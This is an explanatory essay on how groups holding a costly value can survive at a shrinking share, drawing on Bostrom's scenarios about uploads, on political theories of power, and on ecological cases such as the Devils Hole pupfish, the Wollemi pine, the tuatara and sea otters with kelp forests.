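# Survival at a small share and influence over the long-run future

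## Two ways for a costly value to lose out

Some things people value put them at a disadvantage in competition. A shop that closes one day a week for religious reasons sells less than one that opens every day, and a family that spends its evenings on music has fewer hours for paid work. If such a handicap lasts long enough, the people who accept it can lose out to those who don't. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two ways this can happen. Rivals may gradually take over the group's resources until it has none left and dies out, as usually happens when one species displaces another. Or the group may live on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while its share of the population and of the world's wealth steadily shrinks. The group's survival in the second case doesn't settle how much control it still has over its surroundings, the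 decisions it shares with others, prices, or what later generations become.

Bostrom imagines a future in which people can copy human minds into computers. These copies, called uploads, could hand mental tasks such as arithmetic and language to different suppliers of specialised software, and eventually even hand over the decisions about their own lives. An upload that preferred to do its own thinking would be doing so as a hobby, and it would fall behind uploads that bought the cheapest service. In a companion scenario, the winners stay conscious but do only drab, repetitive work, because humour, friendship and sport no longer help them compete. Bostrom calls those who keep their consciousness and their hobbies *eudaemonic agents*, from the Greek word for flourishing. Their rivals are fitness-maximizers, which put everything into growth. Bostrom uses these scenarios to weaken the confidence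 that evolution, left alone, leads somewhere good, and does not predict that any of them will happen.

Which of the two fates the eudaemonic agents would meet depends largely on whether they can hold on to what they own. Bostrom had already drawn the distinction in an appendix to *Existential Risks* (2002), and argued there that near-perfect enforcement of property rights would confine the hobbyists' losses to the relative kind. Without it they would probably go extinct, as less efficient competitors for the same niche. Enforcement of that quality over cosmic distances looked hard to Bostrom in 2002, and the 2004 paper still calls it questionable whether the eudaemonic agents could keep their rivals from seizing their property. (Bostrom counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because of what the rivals' resources could otherwise have gone to.)

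### Cost, share, shelter and survival

A *costly value* is one whose holders grow, earn or reproduce less than their rivals because they act on it, as the self-reliant upload earns less because it does its own accounts. The cost is *irreducible* when no institution can remove it. A shopkeeper who closes on Sundays is at a disadvantage to the shop next door, but a law that closes every shop on Sundays removes that disadvantage, so the cost is reducible. By contrast, a subsidy for people who spend half the day in prayer only shifts the cost of their unworked hours to somebody else.

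Bostrom makes much the same point about whole states. A state that favours eudaemonic living gives up some output and then loses ground to states that do not, so selection reappears between states. The only escape Bostrom sees is a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. Favouring eudaemonic living would still reduce output there, but the singleton would have no outside competitors to lose ground to.

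*Share* means the fraction of some total (people, wealth, energy, matter) that the holders of a value have. The total must be named each time because a monastery might have 1% of a valley's inhabitants and 10% of its farmland. *Shelter* is whatever stops competition from eliminating a costly value: a separate habitat, an advantage of being rare, a law, a subsidy, or the restraint of a stronger party. A tax exemption that keeps the monastery solvent is a shelter. Bostrom proposes another, in which society changes the conditions of competition so that eudaemonic agents are the fittest type in at least one niche.

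A value *survives* if some agents still hold it, however small their share. A religion with twelve remaining believers has survived. Bostrom notes that some eudaemonic agents might survive a struggle with their rivals only by losing their eudaemonic inclinations, or by suppressing them forever to stay competitive. The value would then be lost, for practical purposes, even though the agents survived.

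### The arithmetic of dilution

Take a population of two million, half of whom hold a costly value. The holders keep their number at exactly one million. Their rivals, also one million at the start, grow by 1% a year. After *t* years the holders' share of the population is

1 / (1 + 1.01^*t*)

After 100 years the holders' share is 27%. After 500 years it is 0.7%, and after 1,000 years it is about 0.005%, or one person in 21,000. Nobody has taken anything from the holders, who still number a million, but their rivals now number 21 billion.

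The formula contains only the ratio between the two growth rates, so very different histories produce the same share:

| Holders' yearly change | Rivals' yearly change | Holders after 1,000 years | Holders' share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1% | +2.01% | 21 billion | 0.005% |
| none | +1% | 1 million | 0.005% |
| −0.99% | none | 48 | 0.005% |

The last column alone does not distinguish a civilisation of 21 billion from a band of 48 people who may not survive another winter. All three groups are losing out in Bostrom's second sense, but only the band is also losing out in his first.

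Biologists have the same arithmetic in a standard form, given in LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*, a textbook chapter on how natural selection changes the make-up of a population. Let there be *C* individuals of the costly type and *R* rivals, and suppose that for every offspring a rival leaves, a costly individual leaves 1 − *s*. The number *s* is the cost per generation; at *s* = 0.01 the costly type reproduces 1% less. The quantity to follow is the odds, *C*/*R*. One generation multiplies *R* by some growth factor and *C* by that same factor times (1 − *s*). The growth factor cancels, and what remains is

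new odds = (1 − *s*) × old odds

After *t* generations, the odds are (1 − *s*)^*t* times their starting value. With a cost of 1%, a type that starts level with its rivals falls to odds of one in a million in about 1,375 generations. With a cost of 10%, it takes about 131. The decline doesn't level off. At a cost of 1%, the odds fall by another factor of ten every 229 generations. A small cost makes the decline slower, but for something that reproduces as fast as software, it still might not take long. Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads could double in days or less.

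The odds never reach zero in the model because it leaves out chance. The model also keeps the cost fixed whatever the type's share, but some forms of shelter work by reducing the cost as the type becomes rare.

Relative and absolute loss can also happen together. LibreTexts describes a macaque infected with a monkey virus that carries an HIV gene. Twelve weeks after infection, the animal received an antiviral drug and the amount of virus in its blood began to drop. The original strain was no longer replacing itself and would have declined even without a competitor. A resistant mutant then took over, going from undetectable in week 13 to the whole viral population by week 20.

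A group can lose share without losing anything else only if the total grows. A population of a million, for example, can stay the same size while its share falls only if the number of other people increases. A group can even gain resources as its share falls, as it would if it went from owning five of ten equal farms to ten of a thousand. Bostrom allows that rivals such as property-owning robots with no inner life might leave eudaemonic agents better off despite reducing their fraction of resources, if the rivals enlarged the total enough.

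But this kind of growth cannot continue forever. If the rivals in the example kept growing at 1% a year for 10,000 years, there would be about one of them for every eight atoms in the Earth. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* points out that the part of the universe humanity can reach is finite, as far as anyone can tell. Once all of it is owned, a group whose share of resources falls also has fewer resources, and the distinction between Bostrom's two senses disappears. From then on, a group with a costly value needs a shelter strong enough to stop its share from falling at all, or it will begin to shrink toward extinction.

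### Effect and say

This arithmetic doesn't settle what a group with 0.005% of the population can bring about. The word "influence" covers two things that can be tested separately. A group's *effect* is whatever would be different if the group were absent. Its *say* is whatever would be different if the group kept the same numbers and the same property but wanted something else.

Devils Hole, a flooded limestone cavern in Nevada, shows how widely survival and influence can differ. Its pool, 65 feet long and 10 feet wide, is the only natural home of the Devils Hole pupfish, a relict species left from a population that was common across the region before the ancient lakes dried up. President Truman made the site part of a national monument in 1952. In 1968 the owners of a nearby 12,000-acre ranch began pumping groundwater from the same source. The pool sank, and the rock shelf on which the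 fish spawn began to emerge. The federal government sued, and in *Cappaert v. United States* (1976) the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld an order that limited the pumping to keep the water no more than 3 feet below a marker on the cavern wall.

The ruling still protects the water level, but the fish have barely survived. *Inside Devils Hole*, a US Fish and Wildlife Service article by Morales, reports that divers found about 20 fish in March 2025, after earthquakes sent waves across the shelf that swept away eggs and algae. Biologists then released fish from a captive population, and the count in spring 2026 was 77.

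So a few dozen small fish have constrained a ranch in which the owners had invested more than $7 million. Without the fish, there would be no reason for that particular limit. The fish have a real effect, then, but they have no say. Their needs did influence where the limit was set, since the 3-foot line is roughly the level that keeps most of the shelf under water, and a fish with other needs would have led to another line. But these were needs rather than wants, and they counted only because the government had adopted them as a purpose. The water right belongs to the United States. The Court's rule was that a federal reservation of land carries with it as much unclaimed water as the purpose of the reservation requires. If the purpose had required no water, the same fish would have had no claim under that rule. A small human community could be in much the same position if its guardians decided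 for themselves what was good for it. It would still affect its neighbours, but if it asked for something else and nothing changed, it would have no say over them.

The tests can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose eleven members of a committee split six to five in favour of a motion, and a group of two adds its votes to the six. The motion passes by eight to five. It would have passed without the group, so adding the group's votes had no effect on the outcome. But if the group had wanted the opposite, the motion would have failed by six to seven, so the group did have a say, though no one could tell from the result.

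Political scientists have long measured power by comparisons of this kind. *The Concept of Power* (Dahl 1957) starts from the idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B "would not otherwise do", and expresses this as a difference between probabilities. If the US Senate raises taxes with probability 0.4 when the President appeals for it on television and 0.1 when the President keeps quiet, the President's power is 0.3. For senators, Dahl uses the probabilities that a bill passes when the senator works for it, works against it, or does nothing. The difference in probability between working for the bill and doing nothing is close to an effect, though the effect test is broader because it also counts a pupfish that keeps the water table up without doing anything. The difference between working for the bill and working against it is close to a say.

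Dahl also saw that the second measure easily goes wrong in practice. The available records showed how senators had voted, but little about what they had done beforehand. A senator who waits to see how the majority will vote and then joins it, whom Dahl calls a chameleon, will score as high as anyone on such a record. Agreement between what a group wants and what happens is therefore weak evidence that the group influenced the outcome. To judge its influence, one has to ask what would have happened if the group had wanted something else.

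A small group can get what it wants for years and still fail that test. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) reports a vocabulary proposed by the political theorist Brian Barry. *Luck* is the probability of getting what you want without trying. *Decisiveness* is how much that probability rises if you try, and an actor has more *power* the more opposition it can overcome. If Mexico's interests happen to lie closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but that does not make it more powerful. A group that is protected because this suits a stronger neighbour is lucky in Barry's sense, but only for as long as protecting it serves the neighbour's interests.

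Scholars disagree about how far this idea extends. Keith Dowding, who built on Barry's work, describes capitalists as "systematically lucky" because the structure of society leads governments to look after their interests without their having to do anything. Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists constrain politicians by carrying on their normal business, since a government's chances at the next election depend on how capitalists behave, and that calling this luck hides a good deal of power. The say test gives a result closer to Lukes and Haglund's view. If a government would act differently were investors to want something different, then investors have a say, even if they never lobby, threaten or notice.

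Investors hold a large share of the wealth, so politicians have strong reason to guess what they want. A group that makes up one person in 21,000, or holds a tiny share of the world's resources, cannot count on anyone doing the same for it. Which kinds of influence can a group keep when its share is near zero, and under what conditions?

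## How a costly trait survives at a small share

A type that has a constant fitness disadvantage shrinks relative to its rivals by the same factor every generation until it disappears. Yet many slow-growing, easily outcompeted species survive. Something must be protecting them, and the kind of protection determines how large a share they keep and how easily they could lose it.

### Competitive exclusion

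Such species seem to break the *competitive exclusion principle*, the rule that two species competing for the same resource under constant conditions cannot coexist for long. In 1960 the ecologist Garrett Hardin shortened this to "complete competitors cannot coexist". He thought that even the smallest difference in how efficiently two such species produce offspring would eventually let one replace the other.

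In *Using exclusion rate to unify niche and neutral perspectives on coexistence*, Carmel, Suprunenko and colleagues (2017) split the competitive exclusion principle into two conditions. The competitors must need the same resources (*niche overlap*), and one must be better at capturing or using them. If two species have identical needs and abilities, neither has an advantage, and their numbers drift at random until one reaches zero. In a community of millions, that takes an extremely long time.

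This makes it hard to tell a species that is protected from exclusion from one that is slowly being excluded. For a tree with a 1% disadvantage per generation and a century between generations, a tenfold fall in the odds takes about 23,000 years, so a botanist could study the forest for a whole career and see only coexistence. Carmel and colleagues therefore want ecologists to ask how fast exclusion happens, as well as whether it will eventually happen.

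### Needing different things

One way to avoid exclusion is to use resources that competitors use less, which ecologists call *niche partitioning*. Christie and McNickle (2023), in *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution*, describe a shallow-rooted plant and a deep-rooted plant that draw nutrients from the same soil. As the shallow-rooted plants multiply, they crowd each other more than they crowd the deep-rooted ones, so their growth slows before they can drive the others out.

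The standard model of it is a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. Let *C* be the number of individuals of the costly type and *R* the number of rivals:

d*C*/d*t* = *r*₁*C*(1 − α₁₁*C* − α₁₂*R*)

d*R*/d*t* = *r*₂*R*(1 − α₂₂*R* − α₂₁*C*)

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two numbers change. The symbols *r*₁ and *r*₂ are how fast each type grows without crowding. Each α measures how much one individual slows a type's growth: α₁₁ is the effect of a costly individual on its own type, α₁₂ the effect of a rival on the costly type, α₂₁ the effect of a costly individual on the rivals, and α₂₂ the effect of a rival on other rivals.

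If the rivals have the place to themselves, they stop growing when *R* reaches 1/α₂₂. Now let a few costly individuals arrive. They grow at the rate *r*₁(1 − α₁₂/α₂₂), which is above zero only if α₂₂ is larger than α₁₂. The same argument with the roles swapped gives the other half of the condition, so both types persist if

α₂₂ > α₁₂ and α₁₁ > α₂₁

For both types to persist, each must limit its own growth more than it limits the other's. This condition does not depend on the growth rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, so a type can breed slowly and still persist, as long as it can grow at all in a habitat full of rivals.

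A type can meet the condition and still persist only in small numbers. Suppose α₂₂ is 0.001, so that the rivals alone would settle at 1,000, and each rival limits the costly type's growth almost as much as it limits its own type's (α₁₂ = 0.0009). Each costly individual strongly limits its own type (α₁₁ = 0.01) but barely affects the rivals (α₂₁ = 0.0001). The populations then settle at 999 rivals and 10 costly individuals, or about 1% of the total. If the rivals learn to live on a tenth of what they used before, so that each one limits both types a tenth as much, their number rises to 9,990. There are still 10 costly individuals, but their share falls to 0.1%. In this example the niche protects the costly type's number, while its share depends on how efficient the rivals become.

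A niche may also not stay separate. *The evolution of niche overlap and competitive differences* (Pastore, Barabás and colleagues, 2021) simulated pairs of competing species whose traits could evolve. The species tended to move apart and persist where the environment offered a broad range of ways to live. In narrow environments, they often converged on the same best way of living until one excluded the other.

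### An advantage in being rare

A type can also benefit from rarity itself. Some orchids offer pollinators no nectar and come in two colours, yellow and purple. Insects learn to associate the colour they have met most often with finding no nectar, so the rarer colour does better. When experimenters changed the proportions, each colour's success fell as it became more common. This is called *negative frequency dependence*, in which each member of a type does worse as the type becomes more common. Niche partitioning, predators that concentrate on the most common prey, and diseases that adapt to the most common host can all produce this pattern.

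Yeast is a better example than orchids of a trait with an obvious disadvantage. Baker's yeast can live on table sugar by making an enzyme that splits it into simpler sugars. Making the enzyme uses up resources, and *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* explains that the cell keeps only about 1% of the simpler sugars, while the rest drifts away to neighbouring cells. In *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009) grew enzyme-makers together with a strain that makes none. In most cases both strains survived. When enzyme-makers are rare, simple sugar is scarce, so the 1% they keep gives them an advantage. When they are common, simple sugar is plentiful, and the cells that don't make the enzyme grow faster.

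A small model shows how large a share this kind of shelter supports. Let *p* be the costly type's share of the population, *s* its cost per generation, and *b* the most that rarity can be worth. Suppose the benefit falls in a straight line, from *b* when the type is almost absent to zero when it is the whole population. Its net advantage over its rivals is

*b*(1 − *p*) − *s*

The share grows while this is positive and shrinks while it is negative. It settles where the two terms cancel, at a stable share of

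p* = 1 − s/b

If *s* is as large as *b* or larger, the net advantage is never positive and the type dies out. Holding *b* at 0.101 gives these results:

| Cost *s* | Stable share of the population | Rise in cost that would eliminate the type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 50% | 102% |
| 0.090 | 11% | 12% |
| 0.100 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.102 | none | already too high |

In this model, a small increase in cost can eliminate a type with a 1% share. The type persists indefinitely at a cost of 0.100 but dies out at 0.102. It also recovers very slowly from bad luck, because even at its rarest it outgrows its rivals by only 0.1% a generation. If a bad season cut it from 1% of the population to 0.1%, it would need about 2,200 generations to get back to 0.5%. Christie and McNickle warn more generally that when the advantage of rarity is weak and the environment varies a lot, a type can die out before the advantage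 has had time to help.

This result depends much on the assumption that the benefit falls in a straight line until the type reaches 100% of the population, though. Suppose the benefit instead starts at 0.2 and falls steadily to zero when the type reaches 2%. With a cost of 0.1, the stable share is again 1%, but now the cost would have to double before the type disappeared. The type stays rare because its members get in each other's way almost immediately, and it survives because they do well when there are fewer of them.

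Yenni, Adler and Ernest (2012), in *Strong self-limitation promotes the persistence of rare species*, simulated a plant community and found that rare species lasted a long time if they limited themselves very strongly, while other rare species soon died out by chance. A small share is therefore weak evidence that a trait is at risk of dying out, unless we know what keeps the share small.

The share also has to be measured against the right group. In many damselfly species, some females look like males, and biologists have two explanations for why these females neither take over nor disappear. Falk, Webster and Rubenstein (2026) point out in *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* that the explanations depend on different ratios. If males looking for mates mistake these females for other males, the ratio that matters is male-like females to real males. If males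 instead learn to look for the most common kind of female, only the proportions among females matter, and the resemblance to males is irrelevant.

Two populations with the same proportions of cooperators and cheaters can develop differently if one is denser. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes yeast cells that form clusters, which sink quickly, and single cells that sink with a cluster by attaching to it, without the burden of forming one. The single cells meet plenty of clusters in crowded cultures, but in sparse ones they seldom meet any and have trouble persisting, even though they grow faster than the cells that form clusters.

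### A refuge with limited room

The last kind of shelter is a place that rivals cannot reach or where they do badly. A cliff ledge or a remote island can be such a place, and it has room for only so many individuals. Some species have a refuge in time instead. Christie and McNickle mention small aquatic crustaceans whose resting eggs can be revived after several hundred years, long after the conditions that would have killed the adults have passed.

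A refuge and an advantage of rarity can shelter the same number of individuals today and have very different consequences later. Compare a type that rarity holds at 1% of the population with one that lives in a refuge with room for 100:

| Total population | Type held at 1% by rarity | Type in a refuge for 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 100 (10%) |
| 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 100 (1%) |
| 10 million | 100,000 (1%) | 100 (0.001%) |

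A refuge protects an amount of a trait rather than its share of the total, so the share shrinks toward zero if everything outside the refuge keeps growing. An advantage from being rare protects the share, but if the total collapses, a type that depends on rarity declines with everything else, while a type in a refuge keeps its protected amount.

The example of shallow and deep roots is a mixed case. The two plants grow side by side, but a niche that is a fixed supply of something, such as the nutrients below a certain depth, behaves much like a refuge.

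### Relict species

Grandcolas and Trewick (2016), in *What Is the Meaning of Extreme Phylogenetic Diversity?*, define a *relict species* as the survivor of a group that is mostly extinct. Identifying one requires a family tree, preferably with fossils showing that the missing relatives existed. Many writers also use the word for a population that has shrunk to a small part of its former range, but Grandcolas and Trewick would call that a *remnant*. The Devils Hole pupfish is more of a remnant than a relict by their definition, because it has close relatives living elsewhere in the region.

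Under the stricter definition, a relict need not be rare. Horseshoe crabs, for example, are relicts with a wide distribution. A relict can also keep evolving. The platypus has a kind of venom found in neither reptiles nor other mammals. Darwin thought that what he called living fossils had lasted because they lived in confined areas, with "less varied, and therefore less severe, competition". His explanation describes a refuge well, but it applies to only some relicts.

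The Wollemi pine comes close to fitting this description. In 1994 David Noble, a parks officer, found a stand of unfamiliar conifers in a gorge in Wollemi National Park, New South Wales. Their family had once grown in every Australian state but had retreated as the continent became drier and burned more often. The *National Recovery Plan for the Wollemi Pine* (2025), from Australia's Department of Climate Change, Energy, the Environment and Water, puts the wild population in June 2024 at 45 adults and 46 juveniles. They grow in four stands within 4 square kilometres. An analysis of the tree's genome suggests that it has been a relict for about 120,000 years.

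The gorges stay wetter than the woodland on the ridges above and burn less often, but they protect the pine much less from competitors than from fire. The pine shares its stands with other rainforest trees, and only about 3% of full sunlight reaches the floor of the best-studied stand. Wild seedlings there grow less than a centimetre a year, while seedlings in a glasshouse can grow 60 centimetres.

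Nobody maintained this refuge for most of those 120,000 years, but the state's National Parks and Wildlife Service now protects it, keeping the location secret and limiting visits to essential staff. During the bushfires of 2019–20, crews installed irrigation, dropped water from the air, laid fire retardant around the catchment and fought the fire on the ground. Most of the adult trees survived with their upper canopies intact.

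The authorities have also spread the species beyond the gorge. Since 2005 nurseries have sold Wollemi pines to the public, mainly so that collectors would have no reason to raid the wild ones. Botanic gardens keep a living collection, which *The contribution of horticulture to the conservation of critically endangered Wollemia nobilis* (Offord and Zimmer, 2025) describes as insurance for the wild population. Two new stands in other canyons of the park held 835 saplings in 2024, about nine times the number of wild plants. Under the recovery plan, they will count as part of the wild population only once they produce seedlings and can sustain themselves.

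The tuatara, a New Zealand reptile, is also a relict. It looks like a lizard but is the last living member of a separate order that flourished in the age of the dinosaurs. It once lived throughout the country. Then people brought rats, which wiped it out on the mainland, according to New Zealand's Department of Conservation (2019). It survived on offshore islands, where the sea kept most of the rats away.

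The department counted 32 such islands, while *Tuatara*, in New Zealand's official encyclopedia, Te Ara, gives 37 island populations, some of them founded by conservationists. By far the largest population is on Stephens Island (Takapourewa), which had 30,000 or more tuatara in 2011, according to Te Ara's *Stephens Island tuatara*.

An island's size limits how many tuatara it can hold. Te Ara's *Island refuges* reports that most tuatara islands have 50 to 100 animals per hectare, although parts of Stephens Island may have as many as 2,500. An older Department of Conservation plan lists islands from 0.4 to 3,083 hectares. At the usual density, the smallest would have room for 20 to 40 tuatara.

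Here too, people now do much to keep the refuge safe. Since the 1980s conservation staff have removed rats from almost all the tuatara islands. They have also incubated eggs and moved animals to new homes, sometimes with help from the Māori tribe Ngāti Koata, the guardians of the Stephens Island population. The Otago Daily Times reports that members of the tribe took 44 tuatara to the Orokonui sanctuary in 2012. Brook Waimārama Sanctuary, one of several such sanctuaries now on the mainland, has received 65 animals and gives the species' official status as "At Risk – Recovering".

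### Why small populations stay at risk

Even in a sound refuge, a small population can die out by chance. Suppose each individual leaves one surviving offspring on average, but the actual number varies at random (following a Poisson distribution), so about 37% leave none. Although this population has no tendency to shrink, a group of 20 has about a two-in-three chance of dying out within 100 generations. For a group of 1,000, the chance is about three in a billion. Carmel and colleagues note that once a model includes this kind of random variation, every species in it has some risk of extinction, and there is no longer a sharp line between lasting coexistence and slow exclusion.

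A large population gives little protection against a disaster that strikes everyone at once. Being spread across separate locations helps much more. When the tuatara of Whenuakura Island died out around 1984, the species survived on other islands. All wild Wollemi pines, however, grow in one catchment, where a single severe fire could reach every stand.

Inbreeding works more slowly. In the simplest genetic model, a population of *N* breeding adults loses a fraction 1/(2*N*) of its genetic variation each generation, which is 2.5% for 20 adults and 0.05% for 1,000. The Wollemi pine has exceptionally little variation left, which may partly explain why fewer than 10% of the ovules in its cones become viable seeds. Low variation may also leave the tree less able to adapt to new diseases.

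These problems don't affect every rare species equally. A review of plant invasions, *Spatial pattern of invasion and the evolutionary responses of native plant species*, notes that species that have long been rare may have adapted to it, for instance by becoming better at getting pollinated when few of their kind are nearby. Grandcolas and Trewick cite genetic work that found the same pattern of mutation and diversity in tuatara as in other species.

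Extinction can also happen long after its cause. If adults live for centuries, a population can look healthy long after it has stopped replacing itself. The 2019–20 fires left most adult Wollemi pines standing but killed 92–95% of the seedlings and small juveniles, some of them 60 years old. Replacing those will take 20 to 30 years without fire, and replacing the larger juveniles will take many decades more. Some trunks are more than 500 years old, so counts of adult trees might not reveal a shortage of young ones for generations.

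The delay can also give people time to step in. By the early 1990s nobody had seen a tuatara on Little Barrier Island for ten years, but some were still there. Victoria University of Wellington's *Survey reveals signs of tuatara recovery* (2015) credits a programme that included pest eradication with helping to save them.

### What the survivors affect

The Wollemi pine is one of the dominant trees in all four stands in its gorge. Its fallen branches supply much of the ground litter and may contribute to the soil's acidity. Grandcolas and Trewick suggest that relicts may often use resources in ways that other species do not, so losing one from a small, specialised community could remove a function that nothing else performs.

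The pines have little effect outside their refuge. Seedlings come up no more than about 30 metres downhill from the nearest adult, and the eucalypts on the ridge would presumably grow much the same without the pines below. The pines can survive in four groves with far fewer trees than they would need to change the forest.

The pine's effects on human behaviour reach much further. Because of 91 plants, New South Wales specially protects 5,000 hectares of a national park, firefighters have defended a remote catchment, and gardeners around the world grow a tree that nobody had heard of before 1994. Eradicating rats in New Zealand made the tuatara's islands safer for other threatened species too. Most of these effects depend on people caring whether the two species survive.

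Like the pupfish, the pine and the tuatara affect what people do but have no part in deciding it. If the public lost interest in the pine, its needs would stay the same, but the next fire crew might go elsewhere.

Outsiders can affect the pine without intending to. In 2005 scientists found a root-killing mould in the stand with the most adult trees. Unauthorised visitors had probably carried it there on their boots or equipment.

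## Numbers needed to survive and numbers needed to matter

Conservation biologists distinguish the number of animals a species needs to survive from the number it needs to keep affecting its surroundings. The older measure is the *minimum viable population*. *Minimum Population Sizes for Species Conservation* (Shaffer, 1981) tentatively defined it as the smallest isolated population with a 99% probability of lasting 1,000 years, allowing for chance, a changing environment, loss of genetic variation and natural disasters. A species can meet this definition while having almost no effect on the species around it.

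In *Ecological Effectiveness*, Soulé, Estes and colleagues (2003) proposed a more demanding target, the *ecologically effective* population, which is dense enough to maintain the species' important interactions with other species. They complained that recovery plans under the US Endangered Species Act usually set a goal of about three populations, each just large enough to last a century or so, which they called "symbolic survival". Another American law, the Marine Mammal Protection Act, already had a goal closer to theirs, that a population should not shrink so far that it stops being a significant functioning part of its ecosystem.

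A species that falls below its effective density but still exists is *ecologically extinct*, or functionally extinct. Estes, Duggins and Rathbun (1989) used the term in *The Ecology of Extinctions in Kelp Forest Communities* for a species that is present but no longer interacts significantly with others.

A species can lose its ecological role while it is still common. McConkey and Drake (2006) found that flying foxes in Tonga, which are large fruit-eating bats, cease to function as seed dispersers long before they become rare. Where the bats are numerous, they fight over fruiting trees, and some carry fruit away and drop the seeds elsewhere. Where there are fewer bats, each can eat undisturbed, and the seeds fall under the parent tree.

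### Otters, urchins and kelp

Sea otters are the best-known case. They eat sea urchins, which eat kelp, the large brown seaweeds that form underwater forests along cold coasts. Where otters are common, urchins are scarce and kelp grows thickly. Without otters, urchins often multiply and strip the reef almost bare, leaving what biologists call an urchin barren. Dozens of other species then lose food or shelter.

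Fur hunting made it possible to see this effect. By 1911, when an international treaty protected the otters, probably fewer than 2,000 remained, in thirteen colonies, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Northern Sea Otter (Enhydra lutris kenyoni)* (2023). The species had survived, but most of its old coastline had no otters. Otters then recovered in some places but not others, so by the early 1970s biologists could compare reefs with and without otters. Soulé and colleagues think scientists would probably have missed the otters' importance if they had been abundant everywhere or nearly extinct everywhere.

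Biologists later observed the reverse process in Alaska's Aleutian Islands, where otter numbers began to fall in the late 1980s. By 1993 otters were at about half their equilibrium density, the level at which a population stops growing because its habitat is full. Urchins had roughly doubled, but the kelp was apparently still standing. By 1997 otters had fallen to about 10% of equilibrium density, urchins had increased about eightfold, and the kelp had collapsed across most of the shallow seabed.

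These figures are closer to an inverse proportion between otters and urchins than to the linear relationship Soulé and colleagues describe. With half the otters there were twice as many urchins, and with a tenth of the otters there were eight times as many. The kelp responded much more abruptly. It withstood the loss of half the otters, then collapsed somewhere between 50% and 10% of the original otter numbers.

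Killer whales are the leading suspected cause of the otters' decline. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Northern Sea Otter* also lists changes in the ocean and the effects of fishing as possible causes.

### Why the reef has two stable states

A reef with a given number of otters can often be either a kelp forest or an urchin barren, depending on its history, because each state helps to maintain itself. In a forest, urchins mostly stay still and feed on scraps of kelp that drift down, while the moving fronds knock back any that advance. On a barren, hungry urchins roam the seabed and eat young kelp as soon as it appears.

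There is also a simpler reason, which is that an urchin can eat only so much. Let *K* be the amount of kelp as a fraction of the most the reef can hold, and let *g* be the grazing pressure from urchins. With numbers chosen purely for illustration, the kelp changes at the rate

d*K*/d*t* = *K*(1 − *K*) − *gK*/(0.1 + *K*)

The first term is growth, which is slow both when there is little kelp to grow from and when the reef is crowded. The second term is grazing, which levels off when kelp is plentiful.

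When *K* is close to zero, kelp grows only if *g* is below 0.1. An established forest, though, can persist until *g* passes about 0.30, because it produces more kelp than the urchins can eat. Suppose that *g* is 0.05 when otters are at full density, and that it rises in inverse proportion as otters decline. The reef then settles as follows:

| Otters, as % of full density | Kelp if the reef starts as a forest | Kelp if the reef starts almost bare |
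|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 60% | 92% | 92% |
| 40% | 87% | 0% |
| 20% | 68% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% |

In this model, a declining otter population can fall to about 17% of full density before the kelp forest collapses. A recovering population has to exceed about 50% before the kelp returns. Between those levels, otters can maintain an existing forest but cannot restore a lost one. Ecologists call this dependence on the past *hysteresis*.

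Researchers have estimated the gap on reefs in Tasmania, where a species of urchin has spread south as the sea has warmed. *Climate-driven invasion and incipient warnings of kelp ecosystem collapse* estimates that kelp collapses at about 700 grams of urchins per square metre and recovers only when urchins are reduced to about 70 grams. Removing half the urchins just after a collapse would therefore not bring the kelp back.

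The thresholds also vary from place to place. Otters eat large urchins and leave the small ones. In the Aleutians, young urchins arrive steadily, and enough escape to keep eating new kelp even after many otters have returned. In southeast Alaska, young urchins arrive only in occasional bursts, so most urchins there are large enough for otters to eat, and relatively few otters can bring the kelp forest back. Soulé and colleagues estimate that the effective density of otters can differ tenfold or more, depending on location and whether the population is rising or falling.

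Not every reef fits the two-state picture neatly. Soulé and colleagues describe mixtures of kelp and urchins as unstable and short-lived, but *Southeast Alaskan kelp forests*, which covers three decades of surveys, reports intermediate sites in Sitka Sound with both. At Torch Bay, where otter numbers stayed at or near the most the habitat could support, the reef remained a kelp forest throughout.

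### How many otters are enough?

In *Using Ecological Function to Develop Recovery Criteria for Depleted Species*, Estes, Tinker and Bodkin (2010) tried to quantify the threshold. They assembled 34 surveys of Aleutian reefs, each covering one island in one year, and had otter counts for 17 of them. Almost every island was clearly either forested or barren. The density that best separated the two groups was 6.3 otters per kilometre of coast.

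They suggested judging the otters' recovery by the state of the kelp rather than the number of otters. Divers could classify an island with 95% reliability from as few as six sites. This would also test directly whether the otters were having their former effect, whereas a count has to be compared with a threshold that might be wrong for that island. The threshold of 6.3 otters per kilometre rests on only 17 surveys, and a single number can't account for hysteresis, since an island where otters are returning may need more than that, while one that is losing them may keep its kelp with fewer.

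The latest count for the western Aleutians, from 2021, is 2,405 otters. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service describes their abundance as "extremely low, but stable". At 6.3 per kilometre, they could maintain kelp along about 380 kilometres of coast if they all lived there. The islands have far more coast than that.

A population of 2,405 is healthy if it only has to survive. Around 1970, biologists released 59 Alaskan otters on the coast of Washington State, where hunters had wiped the species out, and many of them died. FOX 13 Seattle's *How drones are helping scientists monitor Washington's recovering sea otters* quotes a Seattle Aquarium scientist who says the population really started with about 10 animals and grew to about 3,000 in some 50 years. That is about 12% growth a year.

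The western Aleutian otters belong to the southwest Alaska stock, which the agency puts at 51,935. The stock as a whole is stable or growing, but about 59% of it lives around Kodiak Island and the neighbouring coast, and less than 5% in the western Aleutians. The entire stock has been legally listed as threatened since 2005, and ECOnews' *Kodiak harbor work could disturb up to 324 threatened sea otters* (2026) still described Kodiak's otters as threatened in November 2026. We can't tell from the legal status or the total which reefs have enough otters to keep their kelp.

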